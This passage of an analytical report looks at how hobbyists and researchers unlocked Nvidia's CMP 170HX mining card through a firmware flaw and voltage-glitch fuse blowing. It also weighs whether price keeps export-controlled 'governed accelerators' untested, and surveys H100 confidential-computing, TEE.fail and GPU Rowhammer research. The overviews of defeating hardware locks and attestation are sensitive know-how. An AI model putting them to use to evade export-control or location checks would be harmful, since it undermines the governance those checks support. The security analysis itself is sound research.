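Hobbyists then made a free tool called CMPUnlocker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* credits Pry's paper as its technical basis, while TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* credits earlier work by Amogh Munikote and others. Both may be right, since such tools usually combine several people's work. Either way, hobbyists built the tool on the best-documented flaw, which an academic had found.

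The table below compares the locked card with an unlocked one. The earlier speeds come from niconiconi's tests. The later ones come from July 2026 tests of eight rented cards, which a user posted in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The two testers used different programs, so small differences mean little.

| Capability | Locked | Unlocked by software |
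|---|---|---|
| Memory, 8 GB version | 8 GB | up to 64 GB |
| Memory, 10 GB version | 10 GB | 40 GB, with 80 GB reported on some cards |
| 32-bit multiply-add, trillion operations per second | 0.39 | 12.6 |
| 64-bit multiply-add, trillion operations per second | 0.18 | 11.6 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 42 | 163 |
| Link to the computer | PCI Express 1.0, four lanes | PCI Express 2.0, four lanes |

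The 32-bit figure matches the theoretical top speed calculated above, so the 32-bit lock was completely gone. King of Computer Media gives 94 trillion operations, but this must be a mistake, because the same line describes a 31-fold increase, which would be about 12 trillion. The 16-bit row somewhat overstates the change because the later test used the chip's matrix units (specialised circuits for AI work), which niconiconi had concluded probably weren't working on the locked card.

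Several locks remained. Arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers, which many compressed AI models use, reached only 44 trillion operations per second, just over a quarter of the card's 16-bit speed. An A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. NVLink still didn't work, nor did memory error correction or the feature that divides one A100 among several users. Owners could get all 16 lanes of the PCI Express link only by soldering on the missing capacitors. King of Computer Media reports that Pry said he had found no way to remove the remaining locks, but he didn't claim that they were unbreakable.

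### How well the unlocked cards worked

Press accounts disagree about how much of the recovered memory is usable. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* warned that buyers might realistically expect 32 or 40 GB from many cards. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *100 dolarlık Nvidia ekran kartı yeniden doğdu* said that versions with SK Hynix memory were fairly stable at 64 GB, but those with Samsung memory became unstable at 80 GB. Nvidia may have disabled some of the memory because it was faulty, and a buyer can't tell until the card is unlocked.

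The forum tests were more encouraging. All eight cards passed a full check of their 64 GB, and the tester recorded no serious hardware faults on a healthy host computer. But the cards were rented, and the server's owner would probably have replaced any bad ones before renting it out. Another participant in the thread hadn't seen anyone on the community's Discord server fail to unlock a card, although people with dead cards may be less likely to post.

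The eight cards had 512 GB of memory in total, enough to run GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters. They produced about 30 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. One participant was paying about $1,100 per card, so a set of eight would cost about $8,800. Tom's Hardware put the price of a single 80 GB A100 at about $11,500 at the time. The comparison leaves out the server, the electricity, and the risk of buying a bad card.

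Some forum members doubted that the cards were useful for language models because their link to the computer was slow. One estimated that an unlocked card would run a 70-billion-parameter model at 2.5 to 4 tokens per second. Another replied that someone had measured 27.3 tokens per second on a similar model, and explained that the slow link matters less when each card handles its own group of layers and passes only a small result to the next. Members also shared working settings and links to reproducible setups, and warned each other about software that crashed.

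These people wanted to run large AI models at home, and their main obstacle was too little memory. One owner, who was connecting an unlocked card to a collection of other small machines, wrote "I do this for learning and fun". This owner reported having no background in computer engineering or software, but could still unlock a card, check its memory and report the result with a finished tool and good instructions.

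### What happened to the price

The CMP 170HX had become even cheaper before the unlock. Tom's Hardware put its resale price at around $250, and forum members remembered prices of $150 or $200. One member said it reached $600 on the day the unlock became public. Another had heard from many buyers who ordered cards on Alibaba at $500 to $600, but the sellers then demanded double or canceled the order.

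Locked cards were selling for $1,500 to $2,200 by 8 August, according to *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Prices in China rose less at first. King of Computer Media reported 3,000 to 4,000 yuan in early August, roughly $400 to $550 at the exchange rates in the article. It also relayed warnings from Chinese media that some sellers were using the news to raise prices on cards they hadn't unlocked or that buyers couldn't unlock.

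By November the 10 GB version cost around $2,500 and the 8 GB version about $3,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. The 8 GB version cost more because it generally had more hidden memory. Within a few months, the unlock had made a card that a hobbyist could afford to ruin expensive enough that most would handle it carefully, which is relevant to how much price explains the absence of a community.

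### The hardware unlock, November 2026

Kate, the researcher who held back her findings, targeted the locks that CMPUnlocker couldn't remove. She used fault injection on the card's power supply during start-up, which let her blow fuses that Nvidia had meant to protect against further change.

A blown fuse can't be repaired, so in a safe design, blowing a fuse would only restrict the chip further. Kate found that blowing some of the GA100's fuses instead relaxes a restriction. An owner who can write to the fuses can therefore permanently turn features back on. TechRadar reports that she demonstrated this on the mining card, but the weakness is in the GA100's design, which the A100 shares.

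Kate tested ten cards. Nine had a full 80 GB of working memory and the tenth had 64 GB. The cards had between 120 and 126 working processor blocks, more than the 108 enabled on a real A100. The GA100 has 128 blocks, but Nvidia enables only 108 on an A100 because few chips come out of the factory perfect. These particular chips weren't rejected for lack of working processors, though they may have failed some other test.

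In one benchmark, an unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 72.5 trillion for an A100. The benchmark didn't use the matrix units that do most AI work, so it doesn't establish that the card is faster than an A100, as some headlines claimed. TechRadar reports that Kate hadn't tested memory error correction or the sharing feature, and hadn't finished the board work needed for NVLink. Tom's Hardware described her best card as running with "the full feature set", but TechRadar's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about what she had and hadn't tried.

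Kate's method took between one and 48 hours per card, including physical work on the board and adjustments for each chip, and a mistake could be permanent. The software unlock is a class break, even if some cards have bad memory. Kate's attack also exploits a design flaw shared by every GA100, but someone still has to repeat the work on each card. A hobbyist might happily spend a weekend on that, but converting thousands of cards would take a workshop with many trained people.

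The parts, on the other hand, were cheap. The attack used a small circuit board built around an $8 microcontroller, and Kate had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design the board. Andrew Huang had to build his own tap for the first Xbox, using equipment and experience from an MIT laboratory. Kate was already skilled, so we can't tell from her project whether a beginner could have done the same with an AI model's help. But the model did some of the design work that used to require an electronics specialist.

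### Nvidia's response

Nvidia had not commented publicly on Kate's findings when TechRadar published its report. She had notified the company's security team beforehand, in keeping with coordinated disclosure. Nvidia can do little about the fuse flaw in cards it has already sold, because the flaw is in the silicon.

The software flaw is different in principle because Nvidia can correct the code and sign a new version, but an owner who wants the unlock has no reason to install it. A fix would help only if the card also rejected the old signed version, and Nvidia can't force updates on most used mining cards, which are on shelves or in home servers.

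Nvidia also had little to lose from the unlock. It had sold these cards five years earlier, and by 2026 had released two newer, much faster generations of accelerator. An unlocked CMP 170HX might replace the occasional purchase of a used A100, but it wouldn't compete with a Blackwell system. Nvidia could ignore the unlock, but it would probably respond differently if somebody published a way to remove an export-control mechanism from a chip it was still selling.

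The flaws may still matter for those newer chips. King of Computer Media notes that the trusted execution environments on the H100 and Blackwell also rely on the kind of highly privileged firmware that Pry attacked. Its account of the paper doesn't describe a successful attack on either chip, and Nvidia may have fixed or redesigned the relevant code since the GA100.

### Gaming cards

Hobbyists have worked on Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards for much longer, though most of them wanted more speed rather than access to the most privileged code. In 2023, a software engineer posting as kefi on Overclock.net, a forum for people who run hardware beyond its rated speed, wanted to install firmware on an RTX 4090 that allowed the card to draw up to 1,000 watts. Nvidia's installation program rejected the firmware because it was for a different board, so kefi altered the program and shared it. The discussion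 grew to 260 posts.

kefi changed only the program that copies firmware onto a card. This let owners choose among existing firmware for different boards, which helped those who wanted higher voltages and power limits. Writing new firmware would have required bypassing the card's own signature check. As niconiconi noted that October, nobody had published a way to do this for recent generations.

In the thread *NVflash FALCON_GSP ready to be used*, an administrator of the TechPowerUp forums noticed that someone had signed another flashing tool from the same period with a certificate that leaked when hackers broke into Nvidia. The CMP 170HX teardown had also used leaked circuit diagrams. Such leaks can save hobbyists months of work, but they create legal trouble for anyone who relies on them openly, as Microsoft's key did for the first Xbox hackers.

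Nvidia clashed more directly with its customers over the hash-rate limiter. In 2021 it began selling GeForce cards that slowed down when they detected Ethereum mining, so that miners would buy its CMP line and leave the gaming cards for gamers. Miners had a financial reason to remove the limit, and tools that partly removed it appeared soon after the cards. One mining program, NBMiner, recovered up to 70% of a card's full mining speed, according to *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs*.

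In February 2022 a program appeared that promised to restore Nvidia GPUs' full mining speed. Tom's Hardware covered the claim in *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*, then removed its links to the program and warned readers that the installer appeared to infect a Windows component. Demand for an unlock was strong enough that criminals could use a fake one as bait. When a tool's code is public, people can check what it does before they run it.

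The limiter is the closest of these cases to a governed accelerator, because it was designed to detect what the owner was doing and slow down a particular kind of work. Mining programs could partly get around it by behaving in ways it handled badly, without anyone breaking the boot ROM or even installing new firmware on the card. A licence or bandwidth limit on an accelerator might fail in the same way, even with secure boot intact.

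Some hobbyists have also altered Nvidia's driver to unlock virtual-GPU features on certain GeForce cards. These features let several virtual machines share one card, and Nvidia reserves them for its professional and data-center products. The change was in software running on users' own computers, and it revealed little about the security of the chip.

### Second-hand servers and commercial shops

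Old accelerators eventually reach hobbyists, who don't have to break a lock to use them. The V100, the generation before the A100, is now cheap enough that people build home servers from several of them. Many V100s are modules made for a special server socket, so sellers offer adapter boards that fit them into ordinary PCs. Owners also have to replace the cooling, which in a data center depends on loud, powerful fans in the server. Once they have solved the problems of connectors, power and noise, the V100 runs their software as it would have in its original server.

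Real A100s also have a small following. niconiconi found a ready-made A100 water-cooling block on sale in China for about $100, so enough people were running these cards outside data centers to support such a product. These users are a hobbyist community in the broad sense. They have physical access to the hardware and some can solder well, but they have mostly had no reason to attack the firmware.

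Repair and upgrade shops in China have more practice with the hardware than most of these hobbyists. They repair accelerators that Nvidia doesn't officially service there, and some rebuild gaming cards with twice the original memory. The work can involve replacing chips that have hundreds of solder connections and finding firmware that recognises the new parts. Some sellers share information that helps them sell their products. For example, niconiconi learned how to disassemble the CMP 170HX partly from a video by a Chinese vendor of cooling kits. The shops publish much less about the techniques that customers pay them for.

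One product of this trade is an unofficial mining version of AMD's Radeon VII desktop card. According to niconiconi, board makers in China built it during the Ethereum boom from the circuit board of AMD's MI50 accelerator, leaving off some components. By 2023 used cards were sold openly for about $100, with professional firmware already installed that restored arithmetic speeds AMD had restricted on the Radeon VII. For most buyers, niconiconi recommended them over the CMP 170HX, although the chip's memory behaviour remained "poorly understood due to the lack of documentation".

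## How far do price and scarcity explain the absence?

Price and scarcity largely explain why hardly any amateurs have an H100, but not why hobbyists who own V100s, which cost roughly as much as a good gaming card, haven't tampered with the firmware. A public cracking community probably needs both cheap units and a locked feature that people want, and no current accelerator offers both.

### The barriers

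A used H100 plug-in card costs about $16,000 to $20,000, according to *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a survey by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs. The module version, which needs a special server, costs $22,000 to $27,000. Both ranges are a marketplace's estimates, and nobody publishes reliable records of completed sales.

New units cost more, and few shops sell them singly. *NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen 5.0 x16 Graphics Card*, a page in the server maker Supermicro's shop, lists the card as out of stock, with an original price of $27,295.40. *Announcement*, from the hardware price tracker Hashrate Index, put the median asking price for a new server with eight H100s in September 2026 at $324,438, or $40,555 per accelerator. Nvidia's newest accelerators mostly come in complete racks. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* gives prices of up to $6.5 million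 for a Blackwell rack and $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, so these prices come to about $90,000 and $108,000 per accelerator.

Hobbyists could wait for prices to fall, but resale prices are falling slowly, and some have risen. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the H100 had lost less than half its price in four years and that the newer B200 was selling for 58% more than at launch. Silicon Data's founder also runs a marketplace for used accelerators, so she has an interest in the market looking healthy. But an index from another vendor, Barkr, which adjusts for differences between models, shows the same trend. In March 2026 it was at a record high, 18% above its July 2024 level.

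The A100 is the exception, at about a quarter of its original price. IntuitionLabs found sellers asking $2,000 to $4,500 for the 40 GB version, and Tom's Hardware valued 9,600 A100s in a retired supercomputer at about $24 million, or $2,500 each. Hashrate Index noted a used board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or about $1,800 each. The cheapest are modules for a special server socket, and one Reddit commenter said they are cheap because "most can't do anything with them".

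Experimenting on an accelerator also risks destroying it, and a company would lose income as well as the hardware. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, charges about $2.70 an hour for an A100, according to Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?*. At that rate, a $2,500 module would earn back its price in under six weeks of continuous rental, before server and electricity costs. A firm with thousands of A100s could easily spare a few, but it has no obvious reason to let anyone experiment on them.

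Laboratory equipment is a smaller barrier than it may seem. Kate's attack on the CMP 170HX used a board built around an $8 microcontroller, and the same kind of board could disturb the power supply of a far more expensive chip. Costs rise steeply if the attacker has to open the package and examine the silicon, which usually means borrowing a microscope from a university or company. Attackers may need to open the package more often with accelerators than with consoles, because an accelerator's memory wiring is sealed inside it.

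Scarcity can stop even a buyer who has the money. Compute Exchange (2026), a marketplace for used accelerators, reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of units. Sellers with customers like that have little reason to sell a single unit to a hobbyist. In China, SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, a daily report from a price-tracking service, described about 100 H100 servers leaving a bonded warehouse in Hong Kong in September 2026. Buyers had to inspect the servers, confirm who owned them and pay in full before moving any. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* records a single quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, which is a little under half a million dollars and about 50% more than the American asking price.

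Export controls raise chip prices for China's repair shops, which are among the groups best equipped to examine the chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese black-market prices for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026.

Individuals do sometimes get hold of a data-center accelerator. In December 2025, a Reddit user offered three unused H100 modules at $18,000 each, according to IntuitionLabs. A buyer would still have needed a server to put them in.

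Power and cooling are less of an obstacle for plug-in cards than for modules. Supermicro rates the H100 card at 350 watts, which a good desktop power supply can deliver. The card has no fan of its own, but water-cooling can replace the server's loud fans, as niconiconi showed on the CMP 170HX. A liquid-cooled rack, however, is impractical to run at home.

Google and Amazon mostly keep their TPU and Trainium chips in their own data centers and rent out time on them, so a hobbyist can't buy one at any price unless it leaks out of a data center.

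### A simple model

A rough way to combine these barriers is to multiply three numbers:

$$\text{likely contributors} = N \times s \times w$$

Here $N$ is the number of units in private hands, $s$ is the share of owners with the skill to attack one, and $w$ is the share of those skilled owners willing to risk their unit. Nobody has measured any of these, so the figures below are guesses that only illustrate the model.

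| Device | Units in private hands | Share with the skill | Share willing | Likely contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular console | 20,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 100 |
| CMP 170HX before the unlock | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 0.08 |

The table assumes that owners of unusual hardware are much more skilled than console owners, which seems likely. Even so, the H100 ends up far behind, because a high price reduces both $N$ and $w$. Digital Citizen described the effect on $w$ when the CMP 170HX became expensive. An experienced enthusiast could reasonably experiment with an unreliable card at $100, but the risk was much harder to ignore above $1,000.

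A break is possible even with an expected 0.08 contributors, since a community needs only one person to extract the firmware. If owners decide independently, the chance that at least one contributor exists is $1 - e^{-0.08}$, or about 8%. If the guess about skill is ten times too low, the expected number rises to 0.8 and the chance to about 55%. The model is therefore compatible with someone attacking an H100 at home, but it makes a hundred such people checking each other's work unlikely.

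The model also assumes that owners never cooperate. Twenty enthusiasts could buy one H100 together for about $900 each and give it to the member best at soldering. Apparently no group has done this, which suggests that $w$ depends on what the owner hopes to gain from a successful attack as well as on the price.

### The cost of ten units

Kate tested ten cards, a reasonable number for a hardware attack meant to be repeatable by others. The table below shows what ten units of each device would cost. The console price is assumed, the CMP 170HX prices are from before and after the unlock, and the H100 price is the middle of the used range for plug-in cards. The last column assumes that one of the ten units breaks and the other nine resell for 10% less than they cost.

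| Device | Price per unit | Cost of ten | Loss after reselling nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | $500 | $5,000 | $950 |
| CMP 170HX before the unlock | $250 | $2,500 | $475 |
| CMP 170HX, November 2026 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $4,750 |
| H100 card, used | $18,000 | $180,000 | $34,200 |

Ten H100s cost $180,000, 72 times as much as ten CMP 170HXs did before the unlock. If all ten died, the attacker would lose the full amount. The loss is much smaller if most of them survive and can be resold, but the attacker still needs the $180,000 up front, and buyers may not pay 90% of the price for a card with wires soldered to it.

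A cost of $180,000 is prohibitive for a hobbyist, but a smuggling ring could treat it as an ordinary business expense because it is less than the price of a single eight-accelerator server. The price of an accelerator therefore keeps out people who would publish a break but does little to stop those who would sell it or use it in secret.

An attacker can often develop a software attack on one card without damaging it. Pry's method for the CMP 170HX, for example, didn't require opening the card. For an H100, the attacker would then need about $18,000 up front and could recover most of it by selling the card.

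### What renting allows

Anyone with a credit card can rent an H100. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Nebius, a GPU cloud provider, raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new rate, a week of continuous use costs $756.

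Rents have been rising, and capacity is sometimes hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that every type of accelerator had sold out for immediate rental in early 2026. Two accounts of the same data from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz differ on how much rents rose during the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% for the H100, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, perhaps because it used figures measured against a steady decline in value. Either way, a serious hobbyist can afford a week's rent.

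A renter can run any program on the accelerator, time its operations and look for ways to see another customer's data. Some providers rent out whole machines, on which the customer can usually replace the driver and send the chip malformed requests to see how it reacts. A software attack like Pry's might begin this way, although a renter who crashes the chip may have to ask the provider to restart it.

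Renters can also test the memory to some extent. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Goodin, in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs*, reported three such attacks in April 2026. Goodin explained that they matter for rented hardware because high-performance cards typically cost $8,000 or more, so dozens of cloud customers often share them. But the researchers ran the attacks on gaming and workstation cards from 2020, which use a different type of memory from the H100. Running such an attack on a shared machine could also corrupt other people's work.

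Someone who rents an accelerator can't take it apart, attach a probe to the board, read the flash chip directly, or restart it thousands of times while changing the voltage. Providers also have good reason to block firmware changes, because the next customer will use the same accelerator.

These limits matter a great deal for governed accelerators, because an export-control lock has to withstand a malicious owner. A renter has the access of a malicious customer, whom cloud companies already try to control. Cheap rental can therefore make attacks by customers well understood while leaving attacks by owners almost unexamined.

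### Price against motive

If price alone explained the absence, cheap accelerators would attract cracking communities whether or not they were locked. The table below sorts the cases by price and by whether the device blocks its owner from something they want.

| | Locked | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Consoles, phones and the used CMP 170HX: hobbyists broke them | The V100: hobbyists made adapters and cooling, with no known cracks |
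| **Costly** | Governed accelerators: untested | The H100 and Blackwell: no known public cracks |

The V100 is the best evidence that motive matters. IntuitionLabs found 32 GB versions for about $530 to $1,200, so some cost less than a still-locked CMP 170HX did after the unlock came out. Some V100 owners solder well, but they have nothing left to unlock once the card fits into a PC and stays cool.

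Buyers of an H100 get nearly everything they paid for. If H100s cost $500, many more people would buy them, and most would start by running a language model. Some might examine the firmware out of curiosity, but curiosity alone hasn't led to any known break of the V100.

A low price and a lock make a public break more likely, but they don't guarantee one, and it can take years. The Xbox One lasted more than twelve years, partly because it was well engineered and partly because its developer mode gave owners some of what they wanted.

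Hobbyists unlocked the CMP 170HX, an accelerator chip, after it became cheap. This doesn't settle whether price protected the A100, because the A100 was more expensive and also had its features turned on. An A100 owner had the same flawed silicon but much less to gain from attacking it.

The leaked A100 diagrams, among other things, also helped. The academic who found the key software flaw may have cared less about the card's price than a hobbyist would. The motive to unlock the cards also grew. Used cards had already fallen to $400 or $500 in 2023, but the software unlock didn't arrive until 2026, when Tom's Hardware linked it to a memory shortage and very high graphics card prices. A cleaner test would need the same locked chip on sale at two very different prices.

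The costly, locked cell isn't completely empty, because the CMP 170HX belonged there in October 2021, when *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021) reported its price. But its buyers were miners, and Nvidia hadn't restricted mining on the card, so they had little to gain from unlocking it.

The H800 is a closer match. Nvidia made it for China in 2023 as an H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the export rules of the time. No public unlock is known. In September 2026, SMM recorded annual contracts at 69,000 yuan a month for an H800 server and 87,000 yuan for an H100 server. An unlock that turned an H800 into an H100 would therefore be worth up to 18,000 yuan a month per server, or 216,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) a year. A company with 100 servers would gain up to about $3 million a year.

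That calculation is generous, because the two prices are only quotes and the H800's limit may be impossible to reverse. It does show that a large operator would have a motive to look for an unlock. One with 100 H800 servers could hire very good engineers to do it, and would have good reason to hide the result from its competitors and Nvidia. Governed accelerators would probably attract the same kind of attacker. A lock would give owners a reason to attack the chip, but few of them would be hobbyists as long as the chip stayed expensive.

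### Does cheap hardware come too late?

The CMP 170HX went on sale in September 2021, and the software unlock came four years and nine months later. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) reported Kate's hardware unlock on 16 November 2026, more than five years after the card's launch. The first public break of the silicon came just over six years after the A100 launched in May 2020.

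These delays can be compared with how long a chip stays useful for developing the most advanced models. In *Part II*, a technical report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that this period ends 2.7 to 3.9 years after the chip's *successor* launches. Their estimate uses data from the research institute Epoch AI on how fast new Nvidia chips displace old ones. Counting from the chip's own launch instead would make the public breaks look later in that period than they were.

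The H100 followed the A100 by about two years. By this estimate, the A100 stayed useful at the frontier for about 4.7 to 5.9 years after its own launch, until some time between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. The first public break of its silicon came in June 2026, shortly after the end of that range. Petrie and Aarne add that old chips would stay useful for longer if installed computing power grew more slowly.

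Hobbyists would probably take much longer to break an accelerator that has no cheap, locked relative. The V100 came out in 2017 and took about nine years to fall to its current price. The CMP 170HX was broken nearly three years after used cards had reached $400 to $500. If a governed accelerator went on sale in 2028 and the same delays applied, hobbyists could afford it in about 2037 and might break it in about 2040. This estimate extrapolates from one example of each delay. AI models may already be shortening the second delay, since Kate used one to design her circuit board, but the first is harder to shorten.

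An accelerator's resale price mostly reflects how useful buyers still find it. It becomes cheap when large customers no longer want it, so people who can only study cheap units will tend to do so when the chip matters less. The CMP 170HX was an exception because Nvidia's locks had made a capable chip nearly worthless to anyone but miners.

Governed accelerators would also need scrutiny fairly early. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building a mechanism into every leading design would take one to four years. Developers could then keep using older chips without it for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so governed chips would take over at the frontier after 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. A public break during that period would give the manufacturer time to correct the next generation. If the break came only in 2040, several generations might already have shipped with the same mistake.

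Older chips stay in use for a long time, though. CoreWeave has extended contracts for A100s to 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Centrum.cz. Most of the work on older chips is inference (running finished models), which doesn't require the newest hardware. Nvidia's T4, a small accelerator from 2018, still rents for about $0.15 an hour, according to a trade report cited by IntuitionLabs.

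How much a late break matters therefore depends on the mechanism's purpose. If a government wants to delay a rival's most advanced training runs by a few years, breaking a 2028 chip in 2040 is too late to affect the outcome. But if a treaty limits the total computing power a country can use, old chips still add to that total, and someone with 9,600 of them could run a great many copies of a model.

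## Who examines accelerators now, and what have they found?

University researchers, security companies and Nvidia itself do nearly all the published security work on accelerators. They have learned a fair amount about the memory on cheaper cards and the software around the chips, but have published very little about the boot ROMs, fuses and security processors of current accelerators.

### The H100's trusted execution environment

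The closest outside look at an H100 comes from IBM Research and Ohio State University. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, examines the chip's trusted execution environment. They presented it in 2026 at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, after releasing an earlier version, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, in July 2025. The team had full control of a server with eight H100s. A new server of that size cost about $324,000 in September 2026, so hardly anyone could repeat the work at home.

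A customer who uses this environment works inside a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts. The accelerator exchanges encrypted data with that virtual machine. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the server and can watch traffic on the PCI Express link, try to replace the card's firmware, or unplug the card. They excluded attackers who open the chip's package and probe the wires inside, because this is difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

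The team described three obstacles. Nvidia publishes only general descriptions of the system, so the researchers had to fill in details from patents, which are worded to cover as many designs as possible. Most of the code is closed. The system is also complicated, because Nvidia added the protection to a large body of older software that moves data in several ways, each needing its own safeguards.

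The researchers added their own code to Nvidia's open-source Linux kernel driver to record what the driver sent to the chip. The 2026 version also mentions nvTrust, Nvidia's open-source attestation tools. CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs use to run work on an accelerator, is largely closed, so the researchers could only load modified libraries and watch its behaviour from outside.

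They traced six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the accelerator, and looked for anything that crossed without protection.

| Route | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the chip's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but most of the labels are readable. An attacker might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | The data is encrypted, but the time a transfer takes hints at its size. |
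| Reports of memory faults | The reports are encrypted. An attacker can see when a new one arrives, which reveals little. |
| Memory shared between processor and accelerator | One command queue is unprotected, though signature checks may still stop altered commands. |
| Erasing memory between customers | The commands are signed but readable, and an attacker could tamper with the signal that erasing has finished. |
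| CUDA | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

These leaks are fairly modest. Someone running the server could learn roughly what a customer's program was doing and perhaps disrupt it, but the researchers didn't report recovering a customer's data or extracting a key. They sent all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. The more serious gap is the CUDA route, which carries the customer's data and model weights. The researchers could only describe what Nvidia would have to encrypt there for the system to be secure.

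They also measured how much of the chip the server's operator can still reach. The server reads the accelerator's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status, through a 16-megabyte window. The team read the whole window four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads. With the protection off, about 8% of the reads returned data, meaning a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned data. Nvidia hasn't documented what most of its registers do, so the team couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous and asked Nvidia to explain them.

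### Guesses about the security processors

An H100 has several small processors that start the chip and protect its secrets. Gu and colleagues took the start-up order from a post by an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. A third processor, SEC2, starts after that. Some boards also carry a separate security chip from Microchip that also checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware, so an attacker would have to get altered firmware past two independent checks.

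Public accounts conflict about which processor produces attestation reports. A 2023 talk at Nvidia's developer conference identified it as the Foundation Security Processor, while Nvidia's patents identify it as SEC2. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which account is right, but argued that the answer doesn't affect security because customers have to trust both processors.

That is reasonable for a customer, but an owner trying to fake an accelerator's location would care which processor can use the chip's private key. According to the team's reading of the patents, the factory burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses, and only SEC2 can read it. The chip then derives the key that signs its attestation reports from that identity key and measurements of its firmware. Nobody outside Nvidia has publicly confirmed this by getting into SEC2 on an H100.

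What outsiders learn about one generation may also not apply to the next, so they may have to redo part of their work. The team found signs in the driver's code that on Blackwell, SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor, the reverse of the H100's startup order. Nvidia seems to be moving security work between processors as it revises its designs.

### An attack through the host processor

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that undermined Nvidia's protection without touching an Nvidia chip. They used less than $1,000 worth of parts to build a device that sits between a server's main processor and its memory and records the traffic. Andrew Huang did roughly the same thing to the first Xbox in 2002, although the traffic he recorded wasn't encrypted.

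Intel and AMD server processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An attacker who records enough traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel processors this way.

Before using an H100's trusted execution environment, a customer checks the virtual machine that controls the accelerator. That check is worthless if the operator can forge the processor's report with a stolen key. Gu and colleagues make the more general point that anyone who takes over the virtual machine has effectively taken over the accelerator's protection too. Intel and AMD responded that their protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind.

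TEE.fail didn't extract a key from an accelerator, so a location check that used only the accelerator's own key would still be secure against the attack, while one that relied on a report from the host processor might not be. The same recording device also wouldn't work on an H100's own memory, because the wires run inside the package. Nvidia relies heavily on that placement. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* explains that the H100 controls access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it while the chip is running.

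### Memory attacks on workstation cards

Academics have made their fastest progress on Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly reading nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a discrete graphics card. The card was Nvidia's RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation model that cloud companies also rent out.

Graphics cards are harder to attack this way than ordinary PCs. Even the machine's administrator can't see where data is physically stored in an Nvidia card's memory, so the team had to infer it from small differences in access time. Each read also takes up to four times as long as on a PC's main processor. The memory restores the charge in each row every few hundredths of a second, so an attacker has only that long to disturb it. The team made up for the slow reads by issuing many in parallel.

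It tested four banks, or sections, of the card's memory and found eight bits that flipped. Even one flip can ruin an AI model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Lin and colleagues report on the project's website that a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

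Four more attacks followed within about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared them by the number of bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000. Teams usually test only a few memory banks, so these figures are extrapolations. Some of the attacks depend on whether the computer's IOMMU, a safeguard that limits which parts of main memory a card can reach, is turned on.

| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte | What it achieved |
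|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Ruined an AI model's accuracy |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Took over the host computer with the IOMMU off |
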